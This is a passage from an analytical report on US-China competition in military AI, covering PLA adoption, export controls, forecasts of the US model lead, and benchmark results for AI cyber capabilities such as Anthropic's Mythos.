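Most of this evidence reaches the public through Americans, many of whom favor tighter restrictions on China. The chairmen of the two House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, and McFaul and Bresnick argue for limits on China's access to American chips. The procurement notices are Chinese documents, which makes them more persuasive than an official's opinion. But many are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, so outsiders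 can't easily check how representative the examples are. Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and readers could easily make that mistake with procurement notices, which list what the PLA wants to buy.

### Data and combat experience

Commercial models learn from public text and images, which contain few of the things a military most needs to recognize. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarizes an article by the Georgetown researchers, reports that the PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs, such as classified images of military equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of different radars. DeepSeek can summarize a report about a radar but can't identify the radar from its signal without recordings to train on.

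The PLA's data also appears to be scattered. Its units have asked for ways to manage and move data across different networks, and for systems that combine satellite observations. Some of the space-related requests were mainly for collecting data that could train an AI system later. Those projects are at an earlier stage than the short deadlines suggest, because a supplier can meet the deadline without giving the PLA a working model.

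China hasn't fought a major war since its 1979 invasion of Vietnam, so it has little combat data. The PLA tries to compensate with simulations, in which officers practice against a modeled enemy. A simulation can produce unlimited data, but if its designers have misjudged how American forces would behave, an AI system trained on that data will learn the same mistake. American forces have much more recent combat experience, but most of it was against far weaker opponents, so their data may not represent a war with China well either.

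### Distrust of officers and of machines

Chinese leaders doubt the judgment of their own officers and worry that the chain of command would be too slow in a fast-moving war. Bresnick thinks this is one reason the PLA wants AI systems that support decisions. This distrust could speed up adoption, since commanders may prefer a machine's advice to that of their subordinates. The Georgetown researchers warn that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as a substitute for inexperienced officers. Integration would then be quick but dangerous, because the officers who relied most on AI recommendations would lack the experience to judge them.

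Chinese military authors have doubts about AI too. Cheung and Lau reviewed their papers and found support for DeepSeek at the National University of Defense Technology and at aircraft design institutes, but also warnings. Some authors had seen the model make unstable or overly aggressive target assignments. In evaluations, defense research institutes found that response times fluctuated, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the test samples were too small to support firm conclusions. Other authors feared that officers couldn't follow the model's reasoning or that an enemy could manipulate it.

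Some of these papers seem less well informed than others. According to Cheung and Lau, one group from an army academy considered R1 too large for small drones and preferred the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two have the same number of parameters. Another paper put DeepSeek at about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size. The warnings about testing are more credible, because American testers face the same problems. Cheung and Lau conclude that adoption is still "nascent", although their evidence is from 2025.

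Chinese defense leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons. If commanders follow that policy, a strike may still have to wait for an officer to approve the target, even when a model recommends it in seconds. An officer who fears punishment for a mistake may pass the decision to a superior.

### Purges and a reorganized command

Xi has removed many of the people who would have to direct these changes. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, lists widespread removals of generals and admirals, some previously unreported, among the Pentagon report's main revelations. In January 2026, the Chinese government announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the department that coordinates joint operations.

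No public source measures how these purges affect AI projects. New commanders may need months to learn about a program before they approve it, and officials who fear an investigation may avoid buying from an unfamiliar company. But removing corrupt officials could improve purchasing in the long run. Small experiments with short deadlines can probably continue without much attention from senior leaders. A system that combines data from the army, navy, air force and missile units needs their commanders to agree, so the purges are more likely to delay it.

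The PLA also reorganized the units that handle much of this data. In April 2024, it split the Strategic Support Force into forces for space, cyber operations and information support, all directly under the Central Military Commission, according to the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025). This could eventually give Xi's commission tighter control over networks. In the meantime, the three new forces have to divide people, systems and data that used to belong to one organization. The institution expects corruption and poor equipment maintenance to keep causing problems for the new space force.

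### Weaker hardware

Chinese hardware is a smaller obstacle for most uses, because running a model takes few chips. DataExa's largest Tianji model, with 130 billion parameters, appears to need six of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, which would fit in one server. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research center at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

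Weak hardware matters more on drones and vehicles. PLA experts want models that can run on small onboard computers, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Each time engineers shrink a model to fit a weaker processor, they have to test it again, which slows updates.

### The two militaries, stage by stage

The United States seems to be ahead in putting AI into wide use, while China probably has an easier time getting permission to use a new domestic model. In between, there is too little evidence to rank them:

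| Stage | United States | China | Which looks faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a new model | Contracts with developers, sometimes after months of talks | Contractors can download open-weight models | China |
| Putting it on a secure network | Almost 7 months for ChatGPT, for unclassified work | Requests for offline models, but no completion dates | Unknown |
| Building a tool for one task | Under 3 months for an Army recruiting chatbot | Deadlines of 3 to 6 months | Similar |
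| Connecting military data | Officials have ordered data catalogs twice since 2021 | Units are still seeking ways to move data between networks | Unknown; both are slow |
| Reaching most office staff | More than 2 million users in one week | No published total | Probably the United States |
| Using AI in joint command | Maven, in development since 2017 and in wide use | Prototypes and vendors' claims | Probably the United States |
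| Building AI into weapons | Many projects, with gaps in monitoring | Vehicles, drones and robot dogs on display or in drills | Unknown |

China has the advantage in the first row, but its forces get a model about seven months behind the best American one. The Pentagon could reduce that advantage by agreeing on terms with several developers in advance, as it did in May 2026.

The fifth and sixth rows favor the United States partly because the Pentagon publishes its successes. The PLA might have a chatbot with a million users and not announce it. Still, American forces have used Maven in real operations, but nobody has publicly identified a Chinese equivalent with a comparable record. The Georgetown researchers also credit the US military with more operational experience, though they describe its purchasing as extremely slow.

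The largest gap in the evidence is how long a tool takes to go from delivery to routine use. Researchers could narrow it by matching each request to the contract that followed and checking whether the same unit later paid for maintenance, more users or a newer model. A unit that keeps paying for a tool is probably using it, while one that publishes the same request again a year later probably isn't. For classified systems, outsiders would have to rely on exercises, leaks or intelligence that governments choose to release. No public evidence so far gives both a start date and an end date for the integration of a single Chinese system.

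## How long do analysts expect a US lead to last, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts of the American lead in AI run from a few months to well past 2035. They differ so much partly because the forecasters have different leads in mind. Anthropic focuses mainly on the lead in models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the policy scholar John Villasenor worry more about who will supply the world's chips. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding study how armies and economies absorb new technology. The AI Futures Project looks at when China might make enough chips of its own.

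| Position | Holders | Expected US lead | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy can lengthen the lead | Anthropic, with support from McGuire on chips | 12 to 24 months in models by 2028 | Washington closes the routes to American chips and models |
| Chip controls backfire | Huang, Villasenor, Bloomberg Intelligence in part | Months, with no end date given | Shortages make China build its own chip industry faster |
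| Adoption decides | Horowitz, Ding, Kyle Chan | Depends on who uses AI better | Countries differ more in using models than in getting them |
| The US leads now, China perhaps later | AI Futures Project | Near zero by 2030, or past 2035 with strict enforcement | China can make advanced chips in quantity in the 2030s |

### One to two years, if the loopholes close

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two versions of the year 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armed forces. In the first, the US government has cut off most smuggled and rented chips, tightened controls on chipmaking tools and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has no match for the new American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models trail by only a few months.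 China deploys AI faster than the United States, which tips the military balance in its favor, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centers in much of the developing world.

These are scenarios, and Anthropic gives no probability for either. It estimates that good policy could achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that policy, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants to stop them from distilling its models.

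The best evidence for a growing lead comes from chip specialists. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. In his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026.

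A large compute gap doesn't necessarily mean a long model lag, but the estimates are at least compatible with one. Anthropic cites a study that puts the US compute advantage at about 11 to 1 if Washington tightens its restrictions. China would need about 12.5 months to make up that gap if its effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 20 months if it grows 4.2-fold, McGuire's figure for annual growth in the compute used for frontier training runs. The slower rate excludes gains from better algorithms, so 12.5 months is the more realistic of the two. At the faster rate, a 24-month lag would require a hundredfold gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to exceed Huawei's by about that much in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese memory, but China would still have its older chips.

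Some Chinese developers are also pessimistic about catching up. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap with American models might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. Both men worked for companies that were short of chips and had a reason to stress the shortage, although admitting weakness doesn't help such companies sell their products.

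Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, treats the idea of a locked-in American lead as hubris. Rhodium, a research firm, expected China to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within months. That forecast already looks partly right, since an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model was comparable at some cyber tasks. But both the forecast and the developer's report came before the November rule on rented chips, and Anthropic's prediction of a longer lead always depended on such rules.

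### The argument that controls backfire

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's. Huawei can spend that money on better chips and software, and customers who have rewritten their programs for Huawei's chips have less reason to return to Nvidia. Eventually Huawei competes with Nvidia abroad too, and the United States loses the sales and the leverage that came with them.

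Villasenor makes this case in Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) and adds that phones, cars and factory machines will increasingly share AI work with data centers. Huawei already sells many such devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips came close to Nvidia's, buyers there would have a good reason to choose Huawei for everything. Villasenor would therefore let American companies sell China highly capable chips, but not the best ones.

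Huang has made a similar argument for years. In written remarks to Congress on December 1, 2026, he warned against ceding AI infrastructure to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). A year earlier, he said the restrictions hadn't slowed China's progress in AI, as the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reported. He accepts some limits on national security grounds. His company would make the sales, in a market he valued at $50 billion last year.

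Chinese chip companies have gained customers. Chinese chips made up almost 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan (2026) in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the main effect of the controls has been faster adoption of Chinese equipment. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* says Huawei has benefited most.

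But market share is a poor measure of success when the US government has barred Nvidia, the main competitor, from selling its best chips in China. Huawei could take the whole Chinese market and still leave China with much less compute than it would have had with Nvidia's chips. McGuire calculates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could add in any year before 2028 or 2029. That is nearly three times China's expected chip output for 2026. The controls would have left China with more compute only if they had sped up Chinese production enough to replace all those imports, and production has not sped up by nearly that much.

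There is some statistical evidence that US controls may also have backfired by increasing developers' interest in Chinese open-source AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to modify them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States, a difference of one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks. The study can't show that the controls caused this difference, because Beijing was promoting open-source AI during the same years. More copying also doesn't mean that China has more chips or better models.

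Bloomberg Intelligence shares only part of this view. Its analyst Robert Lea argued in October that Chinese gains cast doubt on how long American supremacy could last. He based this on a 3% gap in test scores, which is compatible with a lag of eight months. According to the Business Times, Lea also cautioned that only three of the top 15 models on that leaderboard were Chinese and that China's AI industry might not make a profit until 2030.

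Critics doubt that selling American chips to China would slow Huawei. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls to provoke it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and that American chips would help it in the meantime. Bresnick thinks Beijing wants to buy foreign chips while it builds up its own suppliers.

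The H200 could have tested Huang's theory, but Beijing turned most of the chips away. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services company Gavekal, compares Nvidia's plan for China to that of a drug dealer, who gets customers hooked and then uses the power that brings. Chinese officials seem to have noticed this too, and offering them chips can't create much dependence if they won't let their companies rely on Nvidia.

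Chan's view is the most persuasive. The controls slow Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. The argument that they will backfire therefore applies mainly to the 2030s and is little help in predicting who will have the better models in 2028.

### Adoption matters more than invention

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argued that adopting a new way of fighting takes money and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He applied this theory to AI in a 2018 article, using the example of the aircraft carrier. Britain invented the carrier, but its navy was built around battleships and saw the planes mostly as spotters for their guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realized that carriers could attack on their own. Similarly, every country in mid-19th-century Europe had railroads, rifles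 and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly.

Horowitz expected commercial technologies to spread faster than purely military ones, which makes being first less valuable. He thought expensive hardware and compute would slow the spread of AI, but that finished algorithms would spread easily because they are software. PLA contractors now download open-weight models, which fits his prediction. Horowitz, who later served as a Pentagon official, also fears that American companies will make the breakthroughs while old bureaucracies and budget rules hold the government back. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with Schneider, he said China might "get there later, but adopt the upside faster".

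Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, agree that adoption matters most but draw a different lesson about followers. They study general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and depend on changes in other technologies. Electricity is their main example. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which meant reorganizing the whole plant.

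Armed forces likewise took decades to electrify, and they needed civilian engineers and industry to do it. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its civilian electrical industry was weak. Its electricity output per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe therefore reject the idea that commercial technology soon lets lagging militaries catch up, a view they associate partly with Horowitz.

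If they're right, a country with a strong AI industry could keep a military advantage for years after its rival had equal models. But China is a much stronger follower than Russia was, with the world's second-strongest group of AI developers and an enormous electronics industry. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) draws on Ding's later book to argue that use throughout the economy is what counts. On that measure, the United States isn't obviously ahead.

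Chinese policy emphasizes putting AI to use. The government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration in the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2029, according to Rhodium, which calls the targets vague and hard to measure. Chan describes China as racing to make models cheaper, get more people to use them and build them into machines, all at the same time. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

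The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang told the Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", but that China could match or beat the United States at making practical models affordable. That gap may not matter much to a military that mostly wants cheap, dependable tools.

Several American writers worry that the United States is the slower side. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, attributes the American problem to institutions rather than technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) treats the Pentagon's January strategy as an attempt to fix that problem. None of this is a forecast of who will win. The theory explains why a lead in models can be worth little, but how long an American advantage lasts depends on integration times that nobody has measured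 well.

### The United States this decade, China perhaps in the next

The AI Futures Project expects China to trail by three to six months through 2028, even though it estimates that the United States has five times as much compute. It puts the US share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75% and China's at 15%. It expects a short lag because American compute is spread over many companies. If China put chips worth 10% of the world's compute into one national project, a leading American company would have 15% to 20%. The company would have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese project, a gap that takes less than four months to close at tenfold yearly growth.

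The concentration of chips therefore explains much of the difference between this forecast and Anthropic's. The AI Futures Project expected China to start concentrating its chips in 2026, but China hasn't visibly done so yet. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and several smaller developers still compete for them. As long as they do, the gap between the best-equipped laboratories in each country should be more than twofold.

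The AI Futures Project's forecast for the years after 2028 depends on how well the United States enforces its export controls. If enforcement stays as poor as it has been, the project thinks China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s, and the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strict controls that also cover chipmaking equipment and components could delay Chinese self-sufficiency until the late 2030s and preserve a strong lead past 2035.

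China's advantage in electricity would matter more by then. According to Chan, China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and has built the equivalent of the US power grid in four years. American data centers may need more than twice as much power in 2030 as in 2024, and companies already complain of bottlenecks. If China learned to make good chips in large numbers just as American companies ran out of power, it could overtake them in compute.

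The investment firm Bernstein thinks China could catch up with the United States in AI compute by 2035. *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, AllMind AI's brief summary of Bernstein's research, puts China's compute at about one-seventh of America's today. To close that gap in nine years, China's total would have to grow about 24% a year faster than America's. In Bernstein's power-constrained case, China would end up with more than three times as much compute as the United States, which requires growth about 40% a year faster. The gap is widening for now because Huawei produces so much less than Nvidia, so China's compute would have to grow even faster later.

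EU 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the United States will still have roughly 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of the decade, and China 15%. The forecast builds on projections by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't independent support, but it shows that even forecasters who take Chinese competition seriously don't expect equal compute by 2030.

Chinese chips have been catching up in memory speed. Blablová and Rahman found that their speed improved by about 24% a year between 2017 and 2025, compared with 13% for chips from elsewhere. They thought parity might come with the next generation of chips, but the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 still reads its memory only half as fast as Nvidia's B300. If both rates continued, that gap would close in seven or eight years, around 2033.

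How much a Chinese lead in the 2030s would matter depends on when AI makes its biggest advances. The AI Futures Project accepts that China will be in a strong position if those advances come after 2030. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case for the toughest controls is much weaker if superintelligence is further off. An analyst who expects the decisive systems in 2028 should care most about the current compute gap, while one who expects them in 2038 should pay more attention to Chinese factories and power plants.

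### Will AI research make the lead grow?

Anthropic expects the American lead to compound. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and once its models do much of the research, they help build stronger successors. China would then fall further behind even if the compute gap stayed the same.

The AI Futures Project has modeled how much limited compute would slow AI research done by AI systems. In its model, AI systems that multiply the number of top researchers by 1,000 speed up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. A country with more chips would therefore benefit more from AI researchers, and China's larger pool of human talent would matter little by comparison.

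When AI speeds up AI research, the lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than the follower. Suppose China is seven months behind and American research becomes 50% faster while Chinese research doesn't. After a year, American developers have made progress that would have taken 18 months at the old speed, and the lag has grown from seven months to 13. If both sides become 50% faster, China covers the original seven months of progress in less than five, so the lag shrinks. American and Chinese developers both report that their own models are speeding up their work, according to The Decoder. Chinese companies can also use American models for research when they get access to them, which gives them some of the American speed-up.

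In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored unusually high, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

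But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior executives, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Both statements could be true, because AI may be doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The October report deserves more weight because it gives measurements, and an executive promoting a product has reason to stress its importance. On this evidence, compounding is a plausible reason to expect a longer lead in 2028, but it probably hasn't added much to the lead so far.

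### Will the controls hold?

US export controls have had a poor record since 2022. RAND describes a pattern of failures well beyond smuggling. For example, blacklisted Chinese companies built physical bridges to unlisted facilities where they could use advanced chipmaking equipment. Feith describes a gap that opened in 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places like Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the president had said no Chinese buyer should have. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not clarify that these purchases required a license until May 31, 2026.

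Diplomacy has weakened the controls too. The US government wrote a rule that would have automatically covered any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one, then shelved it after Beijing threatened to retaliate. By June 2026, the blacklist was on course for its fewest annual additions in a decade.

Political pressure is now pushing the other way. Huang testified to House members for nearly 12 hours on December 1. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, he acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, though he didn't say they were Nvidia's. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Meeks plans public hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Republicans are angry too. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate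 Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman called the subject a rare case of bipartisan agreement. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said Huang had successfully lobbied to keep chip restrictions out of last year's defense bill.

Better enforcement could be cheap. The AI Futures Project cites recommendations that would cost $57 million in total, including a registry of AI chips and random inspections. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* thinks technology that checks a chip's location could make smuggling negligible, and that only political will is missing.

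Even perfect enforcement against smuggling and rentals would probably not bring the lag to 24 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that these two routes supply 46% of China's AI compute. Losing both would make the compute gap 1.85 times as large, which would add about three months to the lag if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or five months if it grows 4.2-fold. The lag would then rise from the current seven months to between 10 and 12. Stopping half of that supply would add only one or two months. Smuggled chips already in China would also keep working for years.

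To hold a lead of well over 12 months, the United States would need to block distillation, keep Chinese chipmakers short of tools for several years, or benefit from compounding. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that Chinese models will lag by up to nine months after the latest measures, which is consistent with partial enforcement. Anthropic's lower figure of 12 months is therefore an ambitious but reasonable target for 2028. Its upper figure of 24 months would require several uncertain conditions to hold at once.

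### Do new capabilities reach the field in weeks?

Anthropic says a government controlling a model with a new military capability could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Its examples are autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating drone swarms. Existing cases support this timeline for finding software flaws but barely support it for the other two.

Anthropic says Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, the month Mythos Preview went to selected partners, than in all of 2025. The model only had to read code and report flaws, and Mozilla already had engineers who could check and fix them. A military hacking unit with working servers might start using a new model just as quickly, though it would still need access to its targets.

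Targeting and drones depend on much more than the model. Ukraine shows how fast a narrow tool can spread once the equipment around it exists. Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider that average drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15% to 20% of the time, but that software that guides the drone over the last few hundred meters raises the rate above 80% after about 30 minutes of training. However, Ukraine was fighting a major war, already had large numbers of drones and pilots, and could test each change in combat the same day.

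Adding ChatGPT to the Pentagon's main AI platform took almost nine months in peacetime, even for office work. The Carnegie Endowment recommends modernizing tests and oversight rather than removing them, because unreliable systems could endanger soldiers and discourage others from adopting AI. Even if a government skipped the tests, a drone unit would still need compatible aircraft, data and training.

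Anthropic's claim also implies that the United States could lead in models and still trail in deployment. If China could field a model in one month while American forces still took nine, a seven-month American lead in models would become a one-month Chinese lead in deployment. The PLA hasn't shown that it can move that fast, but the possibility is a good reason for Washington to care about its own delays at least as much as about China's chips.

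### When is a weaker model good enough?

The United States and China may both already have models that are good enough for routine work. The Decoder suggests that beyond some level of capability, businesses may prefer a cheap model to the best one, and notes that the coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one. Rhodium describes companies using frontier models for complex tasks and cheaper ones for the rest. Militaries could easily do the same.

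Suppose an American model first became good enough to sort intelligence reports 12 months ago. With a seven-month lag, China has had an equally useful model for five months. Any American advantage in sorting reports now comes only from faster or wider integration, and a new American model next month won't restore the lead in model quality for this task. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* reports that Georgetown researchers describe the PLA as "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and betting on gradual improvements. That approach makes sense if most of the PLA's tasks are like sorting reports.

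It makes less sense for hacking, where the defender can use a better model to find and repair flaws before the attacker finds them. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, said of Mythos that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has a commercial interest in selling smarter models, has said he keeps expecting cheaper and faster models to matter more to him, but that being smarter still seems most important.

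Fast integration matters for both kinds of task, since a better hacking model is no use to a unit that doesn't have it yet. For hacking, fast integration also makes the model lead more valuable, because the unit can use the better model before the rival catches up.

### The advantage window under each position

The advantage window equals the model lag plus China's integration time, minus America's. The table uses rough integration estimates of 9 months for American forces and 5 to 12 months for the PLA, except where a position implies different figures. All figures are in months.

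| Assumption | Model lag | US integration | Chinese integration | American window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first scenario, current integration times | 12 to 24 | 9 | 5 to 12 | 8 to 27 |
| Anthropic's first scenario, both sides field models in a month | 12 to 24 | 1 | 1 | 12 to 24 |
| Backfire, lag still short | 4 to 7 | 9 | 5 to 12 | 0 to 10 |
| Backfire, lag gone | 0 | 9 | 5 to 12 | −4 to 3 |
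| Adoption, with a slow American bureaucracy | 7 | 24 | 12 | −5 |
| Adoption, with weaker Chinese industry | 7 | 36 | 60 | 31 |
| AI Futures Project, through 2028 | 3 to 6 | 9 | 5 to 12 | −1 to 9 |
| China leads in models by six months after 2030 | −6 | 9 | 5 to 12 | −10 to −3 |

The integration times in the two adoption rows are invented. With the same seven-month lag, they produce windows ranging from a five-month Chinese advantage to an American one of two and a half years. The Chinese advantage would result if bureaucracy slowed American adoption, as Horowitz fears. Under Ding and Dafoe's theory, the American advantage could result if China's AI industry turned out to be the weaker base.

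Uncertainty about how long the PLA takes to integrate AI is enough on its own to change the estimated US military lead by seven months, which is as long as the average model lag. Analysts who agree on how far behind Chinese models are could therefore still disagree about whether American forces have an advantage.

The positions differ less on what would help, because faster American integration improves the result in every row. If the backfire argument is right and the model lag disappears, American forces that integrated models in one month would still have an advantage of 4 to 11 months, provided the PLA didn't speed up too.

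## What can a temporary lead achieve, and what are the dangers of acting on it?

A lead of a few months is worth most when a country can use the new capability at once and the results outlast the lead. Finding and fixing flaws in software meets both conditions, while new weapons can take years to build. A temporary lead is also dangerous, because a government that expects to lose it soon has a reason to act before then, and a rival that fears it has a reason to sabotage it.

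### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected organizations so they could repair their software before others had a similar model. The first members of this program, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and helped Mozilla find 271 flaws in an early version of Firefox.

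Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

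How much the model added depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. On an index of about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Twenty-one organizations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos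 Preview is probably better at finding flaws mainly because it makes fewer false reports and better judges which flaws matter.

### How long the lead lasted

Chinese companies matched some of this within months. In June, the cybersecurity company 360 said its new tool could find bugs as well as Mythos, and researchers got similar results from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with extra prompting, according to Mint. In August, Zhipu compared its next model, GLM-5.3, with Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic had introduced in June. The figures are from The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*:

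| Test | Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: identifying and confirming flaws | 83.8% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 78.0% | 54.4% |
| Attack tasks completed in two hours | 181 | 105 |
| Attack tasks completed in six hours | 247 | 130 |

The tie on CyberGym is weak evidence of equality, because Mythos Preview had already scored close to the test's maximum. The other results show a clear American lead. With four more hours, Mythos 5 completed another 66 tasks and GLM-5.3 only 25, so the Chinese model also gained less from the extra time.

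Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similar result. It averaged 17 steps in the July test by UK AISI and CAISI, close to the 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. Kimi K3 was therefore about five months behind on this test. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the network it attacked also had no defenders.

The American lead in finding flaws therefore lasted perhaps two to five months, and the lead in exploiting them longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a consistent lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders.

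### What defenders can do with the time

A repair made during the lead still works after the lead is gone. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in April, the flaw is gone by the time a Chinese model could have found it in September. Attackers can also make lasting gains, such as stolen plans or hidden access to a network. But the United States can't get both benefits from the same flaw, because Chinese and American organizations use much of the same software, and a public repair also stops American hackers from exploiting the flaw.

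Early access helps only defenders who act on it in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats this as a race. The defender has to install its protection before a rival gets a comparable model and before the developer releases the model to everyone. If the defender and the rival both finish at random times with constant odds per month, then:

**chance of protection in time = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

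Here μ is 1 divided by the defender's average time in months, λ is 1 divided by the rival's average time in months, and τ is the number of months until public release. Suppose the rival needs six months on average and public release comes after six months. A defender that needs one month on average has an 86% chance of being protected in time. The chance falls to 63% if the defender needs three months on average, and to 26% if it needs 12. Slow integration can therefore waste a lead in defense, as it can in weapons.

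Restricting a model can also delay defenders more than adversaries. A Chinese intelligence agency may be able to steal the model, distill it or use a domestic equivalent, while a small water utility outside Project Glasswing has to wait. In Commey's illustrative baseline, the adversary takes about 13 months on average to get a substitute and ordinary defenders take 17. Early access therefore has to reach many defenders quickly to be worth much. It doesn't follow that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview to everyone, since that would also have given it to ordinary criminals.

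### Advantages that have to wait for factories

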